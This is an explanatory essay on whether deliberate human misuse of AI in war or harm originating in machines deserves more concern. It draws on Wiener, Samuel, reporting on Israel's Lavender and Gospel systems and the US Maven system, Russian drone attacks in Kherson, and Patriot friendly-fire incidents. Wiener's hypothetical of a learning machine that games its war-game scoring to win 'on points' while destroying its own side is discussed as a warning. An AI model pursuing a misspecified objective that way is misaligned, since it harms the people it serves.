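# Deliberate human misuse of AI in war and harm that originates in machines

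## The claim that people, not machines, are the danger

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, pick out targets, steer weapons and break into computer networks. When such a system contributes to a death, someone may have used it to kill intentionally. This is *deliberate use*, meaning use by people who aim at the resulting harm, whether or not the law permits it. Or the system may have done something that nobody directing it intended, which makes the death a *machine-originated harm*. People who worry about AI in war have disagreed since at least the 1950s about which of these deserves more concern.

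Those who see people as the danger argue that a computer has no reason to kill anyone. It doesn't want land or revenge, and it doesn't fear enemy soldiers. People have killed for all of these reasons, with whatever weapons they had. On this view, how dangerous AI will be in war depends on who has it and what they choose to do with it.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker offers a theoretical basis for this claim. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans have both because natural selection is competitive and gave them drives to dominate rivals and amass resources along with the ability to reason. Computers are not made by that process. Pinker also argues from the history of political repression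 that freedom of thought varies with norms and institutions and hardly at all with technology, since heretics were burned when people still wrote with quills. Applied to war, this argument would suggest paying more attention to generals and their laws than to their equipment.

The argument is about motives, but a thing can kill without a motive, as a land mine does. Getting from "machines have no reason to kill" to "the danger is what people choose" requires the further premise that somebody chose whatever a machine does. Pinker does address the worry that a machine might pursue its instructions to a disastrous end. He calls it self-refuting, because it needs engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it control of the world untested. That is a fair reply to stories about all-powerful AI, but it has much less force against a mediocre targeting program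 with a faulty target list, since engineers don't need to be brilliant to build one or unusually foolish to deploy it too hastily.

### Wiener's sentence

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) made the best-known statement of the claim, though he didn't accept the further premise. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on the prediction of anti-aircraft fire during the Second World War and then founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), his book on cybernetics for general readers, he wrote that the machine's danger to society is "not from the machine itself but from what ...".

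The editor's note introducing Pinker's essay quotes this as a free-standing maxim, but in the book it is a subordinate clause. The full sentence begins "When I say that" and ends with Wiener saying he is "really underlining the warning of Samuel Butler", the Victorian novelist who wrote *Erewhon*. It appears on page 182 of the second edition, published in 1954. The wording can safely be dated only to that edition, because Steve Heims, who introduced the 1989 reprint, says that it differs significantly from the first.

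Wiener was responding to a review of his earlier book by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar. Dubarle had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather data on markets and opinion and compute the state's best move. Wiener replied that nobody need fear such a machine taking control by itself, because it was "far too crude and imperfect" for that. He feared instead that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to increase their control over everyone else. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already making policy in a similarly mechanical way, based on the mathematical theory of games, though without a single governing computer.

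That is the people-are-the-danger view, and Wiener meant it. In a letter that the quotation collection *Norbert Wiener* reproduces, he had refused a request for information about guided missiles, and he observed there that the scientists who built the atomic bomb ended by giving unlimited powers to the people they trusted least. In an essay of 1949, unpublished for six decades, from which Vice prints an extract, he cited the sages of the past for the view that people who gain power are "more likely to use it wrongly than to use it rightly". (He added that they are also likelier to use it stupidly than intelligently, which is a different failing.)

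Wiener's 1954 passage has two qualifications that are missing from the maxim that people, not machines, are the danger. First, he wrote that the machine's weakness had saved people from its domination "so far", and that it could not "yet" cope with the range of human situations, so his reassurance depended on how limited machines were at the time. Second, he discussed Samuel Butler, whose machines cannot act alone and conquer mankind by using people as their organs. Wiener warned against taking Butler too seriously, but a few pages later he counted armies, bureaus and corporations as machines when they use people as cogs. He is therefore a poor source for the argument that people are to blame and machines are not.

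### Wiener's other worry

Three pages after the famous sentence, Wiener wrote that a machine which learns "will in no way be obliged" to decide as its owners would have. He had already discussed the engineer Claude Shannon's suggestion that a chess-playing machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations, a prospect he called imminent and dangerous. By the end of the decade he had a working example of a learning machine and based a full argument on it.

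Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) begins by disputing the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody put in. His evidence was a checkers program whose programmer had given it a list of factors to consider, such as pieces taken and freedom to move. From time to time the program stopped playing and worked out from its past games which weighting of those factors went best with winning. After some hours it could beat the man who wrote it. Because the program had set the weights itself, he could not have predicted its play, even though he had chosen the factors.

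Wiener then argued that even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, understanding takes time, and the machine may finish first, as a car may hit a wall before the driver reacts. He also argued that an off switch is not enough, because the operator may lack the information to know when to press it. He compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

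His third step concerned war directly. He expected learning machines to help program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so the designers would have to use war games, which are scored by a rule. If the rule differs from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but destroys the country. Pinker's point about motives is true here, since the machine has no desire to kill and its owners don't want to die. The catastrophe can happen anyway, because it doesn't require a motive.

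Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, disagreed with the use Wiener made of his work. In a September 1960 reply, abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article.

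Samuel and Wiener largely agree about how the program worked, but they disagree about whether its moves belong to Samuel because he wrote the rule that led to them. Samuel has a point about wills. But Wiener's concern begins with the "subsidiary" intentions, because a person can write a rule without knowing where it leads. Samuel also allowed one exception, "an infrequent case of malfunctioning", which in a weapon can cause a massacre.

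In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated August 1963, Wiener took the worry further into nuclear strategy. He wrote that a machine playing a war game for victory will pursue it even through the extermination of its own side, unless its definition of winning includes survival. He thought the United States or the Soviet Union might be considering letting learning machines choose when to use the bomb, though he offered no evidence beyond knowing nothing that contradicted it. He also doubted the then popular remedy of a "failsafe" device, which makes a system break down harmlessly, because it helps against dangers engineers already understand but very little against those nobody has recognised.

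In the same book, Wiener still blames people. He described a type of official who welcomes the machine because it takes a dreadful decision off his hands, and he predicted that whoever pushes the button in the last atomic war will soothe his conscience this way. He held both views without contradiction, since people may use machines to do evil and machines may also do what no one ordered. People may then excuse the evil they do by blaming the machine.

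### Where the person stands

Wiener's button is a single device, but present-day military AI takes several forms. Sorting them by what is left for a person to do helps show whether people or machines are the danger.

A *decision-support system* finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. It might go through a week of drone footage and mark one warehouse as a probable rocket store. An officer then reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the strike. The value of that review depends on how much time and information the officer has.

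Once someone activates an *autonomous weapon*, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For example, a munition may circle over an area until its sensors pick up an enemy radar, then dive on it. The broadcaster A News points out, in an explainer on the treaty talks in Geneva, that the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if the pilot decides whether to fire. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

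An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. It need not be a weapon. An officer might tell one to map the weak points of an enemy's supply network, and it might then spend hours running searches, writing programs and trying passwords. The person sets the task and the permissions at the start and sees a result at the end, but the agent may take hundreds of steps in between that nobody reads.

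The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, already applies to attacks that use any of these, and three of its duties come up again and again:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the former. A gunner may shell an ammunition depot but not the bakery across the road.
- **Proportionality.** Even against a lawful target, attackers must hold back if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military gain. One sniper on the roof doesn't justify flattening an apartment block full of families.
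- **Precaution.** Attackers must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. If a bridge carries commuters by day and only army trucks by night, and the strike can wait, it should wait for night.

States have not agreed on additional rules specifically for autonomous weapons. A News reports that a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave government experts two more years to work on an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

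### The trouble with "misuse"

In most discussion of AI safety, "misuse" is easy to define. If a customer asks a company's chatbot for help with a poisoning, that is misuse because the customer wants to cause harm that the company forbids and the law punishes. In war, a user may intend harm that the company permits, the law permits, or both.

Some deliberate killing in war is lawful. An artillery crew that kills enemy soldiers with an AI-guided shell intends their deaths but ordinarily breaks no rule. If the crew fires the same kind of shell at soldiers who have surrendered, it commits a war crime, even though the AI works equally well in both cases.

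The maker's intention is no better as a guide. If a government commissions a system to track down and kill the members of an ethnic minority, its soldiers can follow the manual exactly and still commit an atrocity. The manufacturer of a hobby drone would certainly call it misuse if villagers used the drone to drop a grenade on an invading tank, but a lawyer might well find nothing wrong with it.

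So a workable definition of misuse can't depend on what the maker intended. *Misuse* is deliberate use that breaks the law of war or wrongs its victims, and a weapon that works exactly as designed can be misused. The definition includes wronging victims because law and morality don't always coincide. An invading army, for example, can follow every rule of combat in a war its government had no right to start. This definition makes misuse harder to count than deliberate use, because an investigator has to establish what people were aiming at and then judge whether the use was unlawful or wrong. Honest lawyers often disagree on such judgments, particularly about proportionality.

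Some deaths fit neither "deliberate human misuse" nor "harm that originates in machines". A commander may use a targeting program despite knowing that it picks the wrong person at a certain rate. The commander doesn't intend those deaths but can foresee them. Using a system while knowing of and accepting a serious risk of unlawful harm is *reckless use*. The resulting harm is attributed to people, even though a machine made the error.

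### Three questions in one

The claim that people, not machines, are the danger could answer any of three questions, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

Determining which harm is more frequent requires counting deaths and finding out how each came about. The second task is harder because, as A News notes, public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

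A count of past deaths is a poor guide to which harm could be the largest, since a single event could exceed everything before it. Wiener made this point about nuclear war, saying there were no experts on it because nobody had lived through one in which both sides used the bomb. Estimates of the worst a machine error could do have the same weakness, as do estimates of the worst a government could do on purpose with the same machines.

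Counting or forecasting harms can't settle whether deliberate misuse is morally worse than harm that originates in machines. Most people think a murderer who kills one person has done something worse than a mechanic whose honest mistake kills ten, even though they accept that the mechanic caused more deaths.

Someone could believe without contradiction that people who mean to kill cause most of the deaths, that a machine error could cause the most deaths in a single event, and that the deliberate killings are still morally worse.

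## How people use AI to kill on purpose

An army that plans to kill someone from the air decides who counts as a target, collects data that might reveal such people, ranks them, sets how many civilians may die alongside each one, and checks the evidence. After attacking, it assesses the damage and decides whether to attack again. Software can now help with every step, but at each one somebody makes a choice that does much to determine who dies. The software lets the army carry out that choice faster, against more people or from further away.

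The most detailed account of the sequence comes from the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas, the armed group that governed the territory, led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people. It concerns two decision-support systems, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to bomb, and Lavender, which rates people by how likely they are to be militants. Yuval Abraham's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published by +972 Magazine in November 2023, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. His *‘Lavender’* (2024), published the following April, drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. Abraham does not name the six, and Fortune (2024) warned that it could not verify their claims.

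In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said it was "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that the IDF uses them to strike unlawfully. It kept this position when it updated the statement in October 2026. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence they already have. It says an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike.

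The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. In both, the army runs software over intelligence about suspected militants and a person handles the output before any bombing, but the accounts differ over what that person did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares them and cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who call the tools only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. But even an army with strict rules can let its officers skip them in the first weeks of a war.

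In April 2024 the IDF denied using an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces. This denial is hard to accept as it stands, because Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, explained a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, though it could not document when or where the army used any of its tools. The evidence that a program for scoring people exists is therefore good, but the reports of careless review depend on the accounts of the unnamed officers.

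### Who counts as a target

In Israel's earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could bomb at home even with civilians around him. There were only a few dozen, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After 7 October, commanders chose to extend the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. Nobody had kept track of the junior men, so the army turned to Lavender, software that made the policy practicable by finding them.

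Targeting the wider category isn't necessarily unlawful, since armies may generally attack members of an enemy armed group. But rank matters to proportionality, because killing a private brings less military gain than killing a brigade commander and so justifies less harm to civilians nearby. It is also unclear who belongs in the category. One source asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary counts as an operative, and whether a man who has left Hamas does. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the army sometimes used a broader definition, and that Lavender then flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

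The Israeli army also bombed what it called "power targets", a category that included residential towers, banks and government offices. By its own count, these made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days. Intelligence sources who had worked on such targets in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that the purpose was to hurt civilians so that they would put pressure on Hamas, and that the army used one floor's tie to Hamas as an excuse to bring down a whole tower. The air force's chief of staff said that every one of these attacks had a legitimate military target. If the sources are right, this is plainly misuse, and it doesn't require a machine error, because a program that finds a Hamas link in one building after another would be doing what its users wanted.

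### Data and scores

Lavender uses data from Israel's mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it the records of people they already believed to be militants. The program looked for traits those people shared, searched for the same traits in everyone else, and rated almost every resident from 1 to 100.

Human Rights Watch says the likely method is *positive unlabelled learning*, which trains a program on a list of suspected militants and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has confirmed. The program can learn what a militant's records tend to look like, but it has no verified civilians for comparison. If a shopkeeper's phone records resemble a militant's, the program can't use the data to tell the two apart.

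A 2021 book on military AI, which the commander of Unit 8200 published under his initials, gives examples of traits that might raise a person's rating, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. In peacetime, those traits might suggest a link to militants. During the bombing, people fled from place to place and gave their phones to relatives, so the war made ordinary families fit the profile more closely.

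People influenced the scores partly by choosing the training examples. A source who had worked with the data science team told Abraham that these included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The source thought this made the program more likely to pick out civilians, because it had learnt to treat civilian patterns of communication as suspicious.

Officers also chose the score above which a person became a target. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit for more targets, and that on days when the list ran out, the army attacked at a lower threshold. A lower threshold adds people whom the program rated as less likely to be militants.

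At this step, the software increases the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war its AI-based system produced 100 a day. A shortage of targets had previously limited the bombing, though nobody had designed it to. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 the IDF reported attacking 15,000 targets in 35 days, an average of 429 a day, compared with 136 a day in 2021.

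### The permitted toll

Someone has to decide how many other people a strike on a home may kill. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative whom Lavender marked, when previously it had allowed none for that rank. On several occasions it approved more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. The earlier investigation described an order, "Collateral Damage 5", which released every target file for a strike expected to kill five civilians or fewer. The IDF says its procedures forbid approval by category and require a separate assessment for each strike.

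Software also helps to estimate how many people are in the area. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake, which divided Gaza into 620 blocks. The data included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, along with figures on civilian movements. Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm exactly how the military used it, but it resembled what journalists had seen of a system that tracked more than a million phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and such a system misses people whose phones have run out of charge, so a commander could conclude that a crowded block was nearly empty.

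Suppose the army bombs the homes of ten men whom Lavender marked. At the 10% error rate that Abraham's sources gave, one of the ten on average isn't a militant. A limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike allows up to 150 other civilians to die. The actual average must have been far lower, because 15 deaths for each of the 37,000 people on the reported list would come to 555,000, nearly a quarter of Gaza's population. But even if each strike killed just one bystander, the ten strikes would kill eleven civilians: the misidentified man, the person near him, and nine people near real militants. Those nine would die even if Lavender made no mistakes, because of where the army chose to strike and how many deaths it chose to accept.

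### Twenty seconds of review

The accounts conflict most over how officers reviewed targets. Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior targets, the only remaining check was whether the person was male. The military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman's name suggested an error, but the check could not catch a man listed by mistake. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target.

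If Lavender flagged 37,000 people and had a 10% error rate, as reported, it misidentified about 3,700 of them. If officers spent the reported 20 seconds on each person, reviewing the whole list took about 206 hours, or a little over five 40-hour weeks for one person.

All three inputs come from unnamed officers, and all three are softer than they look:

- **37,000 people.** Four sources gave this figure, but B. described it as a peak and said that the number changed constantly with the threshold. The IDF denies that any such kill list existed.
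- **A 10% error rate.** Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it was right about 90% of them. Because the sample came from selected people and not from the whole population, the rate is at least the right kind of figure to multiply by 37,000. If the sample had 300 people in it, the usual margin of error would put the true rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, which means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.
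- **20 seconds.** This is one officer's description of a habit. B. said that verification took "just a few seconds".

To measure the error rate, the staff checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which is broader than whether he fought for it. If they counted Hamas policemen as correct results, the share of civilians on the list was higher than 10%. The rate also applies only to the threshold the army was using when it drew the sample, and a lower threshold would add more doubtful names. So if the officers' account is broadly true, 3,700 is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of the civilians marked, not killed, when the list was at its peak.

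At 206 hours in total, the review seems to have been brief partly by choice. Spending an hour on each person would have taken 37,000 hours. Kochavi had said that the army's target unit included hundreds of officers and soldiers, and 200 people could have done the work in 185 hours each, or less than five working weeks. They had other duties, and investigating someone properly may take much longer than an hour. A source who defended the practice said that in war there is no time to build a case against every target. But he also said that "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in a junior militant, and that the army was willing to accept the errors.

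On this account the army's use of Lavender was deliberate towards the militants it meant to kill and reckless towards the men it misidentified.

### From the bomb to the next list

Abraham's sources said that the army located marked men with a program called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked them and alerted operators when one entered his family's home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military has a tool that uses phone locations to do this, but could not confirm other technical details.

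The officers said that the army bombed men at home, usually at night with their families present, because they were easier to find there than during military activity. The army also chose the bombs, and for junior men it preferred unguided ones because precision bombs were expensive and scarce. The software let operators wait for thousands of men at once and strike each as he came home. It was sometimes wrong about whether a man was home, because a phone can be in a different place from its owner, and several times the bomb destroyed the house when the man wasn't in it.

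After a strike, an army can examine the damage to find dead civilians and correct its estimates, or to find surviving enemies and attack them again. In 2026 the United States had a system that could do the second within minutes.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials have spoken on the record about the AI they used there. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven grew out of a 2017 project to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts.

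Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence into a single picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask it for a list of a certain kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. Once the commander picks one, Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike and suggests a direction of attack and a munition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems for this and could now do it by clicking on a screen. After the attack, Maven can process the damage reports and generate a new target list. According to Military Times, it also drafts a legal justification for each strike.

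Since late 2024 Maven had included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Because Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon later barred it from military work and turned to OpenAI and other companies instead.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Washington Post figures cited by Military Times. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is somewhat fewer per day than the IDF reported for the first five weeks in Gaza, although the two militaries may count targets differently. The White House said all were legitimate military targets. News organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and a strike on the first day hit a school in Minab.

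It isn't clear how much of this pace was due to Maven. Military Times credits it with hundreds of sets of coordinates on the first day, but planners may have found other targets by other means. The pace of a campaign this size also depends on missiles and aircraft. Still, the officers who ran the campaign considered the speed important. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

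A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Each may have got more than 86 seconds of attention, because officers can review targets at the same time and approve some of them in advance. But careful review at this pace takes a great many reviewers. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, worries that approval could become a formality as people come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

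Early in 2026, Military Times reports, the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and reduced the regional command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. The Americans could therefore produce new targets within minutes but had only one person on the team that assessed how many civilians the previous strikes had killed, and both the fast targeting and the staff cuts were human decisions.

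Reason's *AI Warfare Is Boring but Deadly* argues that AI has so far changed war mainly by letting analysts and staff officers mark people for death with less effort and less thought. Leaders above them still decide whom to fight, and pilots still fire the weapons. There is good evidence from both wars that AI saves effort. Whether officers also think less is harder to establish from outside, because it depends on what they do with the time they save.

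### The pilots of Kherson

There is much better evidence from Ukraine that people meant to kill civilians. The Russian army withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022 and took up positions across the Dnipro River. From there, its drone operators have hunted civilians on the Ukrainian side since July 2024. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the United Nations Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, concluded that these attacks amount to murder as a crime against humanity and that their primary purpose was to spread terror. The Commission interviewed 91 people from the affected areas, examined more than 300 videos of attacks, and matched 124 of the videos to a location.

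The operators mostly used ordinary commercial drones modified to drop explosives. The Chinese company DJI, whose drones appear most often in the footage, says that its products are not for military use and that it suspended business in both countries in April 2022. Each drone carried a camera that showed the operator the target in real time. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the Commission found no soldiers or military equipment nearby in the incidents it investigated. In January 2025 a woman walking her dog saw two drones coming and hid under a bush, and their operators dropped an explosive on either side of her. Some operators waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before they dropped the bomb, and others attacked ambulances.

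Telegram channels linked to the Russian units published the footage, often set to music. One post said that "any movement is a target". This material is evidence of what the attackers knew and wanted, which investigators usually have to infer.

By May 2025 the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians. In a second report that October, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) extended the affected area from 100 to over 300 kilometres of riverfront and cited local authorities' count of more than 200 dead and 2,000 injured. It also added the crime of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes. The Commission investigated Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians but couldn't reach a conclusion. Russia gave it no access and did not answer its questions.

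The October report describes the drones used in Kherson as remotely piloted, and neither report attributes the choice of victims to software, so it would be a mistake to cite the attacks as a case of AI misuse. A person watched a screen, picked someone out and released the explosive. The drones let that person kill from a distance with a cheap weapon that could fly back for another load. The attacks show that soldiers will use cheap machines to murder civilians if their commanders want or allow it, but they provide little evidence of what AI adds.

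The drone attacks in Kherson suggest what AI could add. The region's governor counted about 3,300 Russian drone attacks and seven deaths in the thirty days to mid-August 2024. Each attack of this kind occupies a pilot, who has to find a victim and sometimes chase them. Software that did the searching and chasing would remove that limit. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because soldiers camouflage themselves, and that it works better against targets in the open. People cycling to work are in the open, so a program that is poor at finding dug-in troops might be quite good at finding civilians, though this is a guess about future weapons and has not happened in Kherson.

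### Whether AI targeting spares civilians

The strongest defence of these systems is that they save civilian lives. In November 2023 an Israeli intelligence official said that the Gospel allowed precise strikes with "minimal damage to non-combatants". OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that the system reduced civilian casualties and critics' reply that it was unproven. The IDF argues that analysts make fewer mistakes when they can see all the relevant intelligence rather than only part of it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence research institute, grants that machine learning could in theory make analysts' decisions much more accurate.

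Human judgement is also poor in some circumstances. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do lead soldiers to kill people they shouldn't. But B. also said that the machine "did it coldly", and that this made it easier. Taking rage out of the decision may therefore also make soldiers less reluctant to kill.

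Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Military Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures predate the Iran war and measure only object recognition, so they don't show how well an analyst performs with Maven's help. RUSI saw no indication that the IDF had a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use.

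A gain in accuracy might not save lives. If a tool halves civilian deaths per strike but lets an army carry out four times as many strikes, twice as many civilians die. Israel attacked about 3.1 times as many targets per day in the first weeks of the 2023 war as in 2021. Civilian deaths per target would have had to fall by more than two-thirds to keep the daily toll the same.

The harm per target seems to have risen. United Nations data cited by +972 Magazine show that at least 312 families in Gaza had lost ten or more members by 11 November 2023. In the 2014 war, before the army had the Gospel, the number was 20. That is about 21 such families per 1,000 targets attacked in 2023, roughly six times the 2014 rate of between three and four.

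This comparison is crude because some of those families may have died from artillery or other ground fire, and because the army had changed its methods in ways unrelated to software. It had largely stopped firing small warning shots at roofs before bombing a building, and according to the intelligence sources, it accepted far more civilian deaths per target. The figures therefore don't show that AI made the strikes deadlier, but they are evidence against the claim that it spared civilians in practice, since any accuracy the tools added was too small to offset those other changes. A fair test would compare strikes with and without the tools under the same limit on civilian deaths, and would need records of when and where the army used them.

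An army that wants to spare civilians can use the time that software saves to check each target more carefully. It can also accept a lower chance of killing the person it is after. In 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of a Hamas commander. The bomb killed him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, and caused an outcry in Israel. The next year the air force bombed a meeting of top Hamas leaders in a residential building. It used a quarter-ton bomb, despite fears that this would be too weak, and the leaders escaped.

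## How machines cause harm that no one ordered

The officers who bombed homes in Gaza and the pilots who hunted people in Kherson meant to kill someone. Harm that originates in a machine involves no such intent. A system may mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile or fail to convey correct information to its crew, or a part may break. A program without faults may also carry out its task in a way nobody foresaw. People built, fielded and trusted every machine described below, so they always have some part in the harm, but how large a part varies greatly between cases.

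### Friendly aircraft and the Patriot

The Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one by its flight path and other features, then shows the crew a symbol. When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews were there to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

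In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened. As the pilot began his descent, the Tornado's flight path met a missile battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery sent a radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

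Several things had gone wrong before that minute. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. The battery had no codes loaded for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had limited information about the surrounding airspace. The planners of the return route had not allowed for the batteries' positions. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

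On 2 April, Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 as its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was flying back to his aircraft carrier, according to The Register (2004). This time the computer had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%.

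### Why a tiny error rate killed three people

The Patriot almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, yet two of the 11 targets it picked were wrong. This happened because the *base rate*, here the proportion of enemy missiles among everything in the sky, was low.

In 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles, according to the public summary of an inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The Board rounds this to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

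Suppose the system recognises every enemy missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, it would still raise 50 alarms, 41 of them for friendly aircraft.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 31% |
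| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |

The last row matches the actual record if crews fired every time the computer raised a false alarm. In that case, the system handled 99.995% of friendly flights correctly. If crews sometimes held their fire after a false alarm, the system made more mistakes. A single flight could also pass several batteries, each of which might misidentify it. If each of the Patriot force's roughly 60 fire units had tracked every flight, there would have been 2.46 million chances for a mistake. The Board puts the possible number in the millions.

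The Patriot's alarms would have been much more reliable in a war with more enemy missiles. If an enemy had fired 1,000 missiles during those 41,000 flights, an error rate of one in 1,000 would have made only about 4% of the alarms false. The Board says that the Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was "a poor match" for Iraq.

An accuracy figure is little help in judging danger unless we also know how many harmless things the system will look at. The Pentagon's figure of about 60% for Maven is the share of objects that the software identified correctly. It does not measure how often Maven marked an ordinary lorry as a missile launcher. Most cities contain far more lorries than launchers, so even a low rate of such errors could mark many lorries as launchers.

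The calculation simplifies by assuming that errors fall on flights at random. The Tornado's chance of being mistaken for a missile was far higher than one in 20,500 once it had a dead transponder and was descending towards a battery. Because the risk is concentrated in conditions like these, a few specific changes could remove much of it. The Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the encrypted transponder system, which had performed very poorly in many earlier exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix the system.

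Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that Iraq's air force was grounded, so there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. His simpler safeguard, a rule against shooting at aircraft, would have helped only if the computer had first recognised the aircraft, because the crews thought they were firing at missiles.

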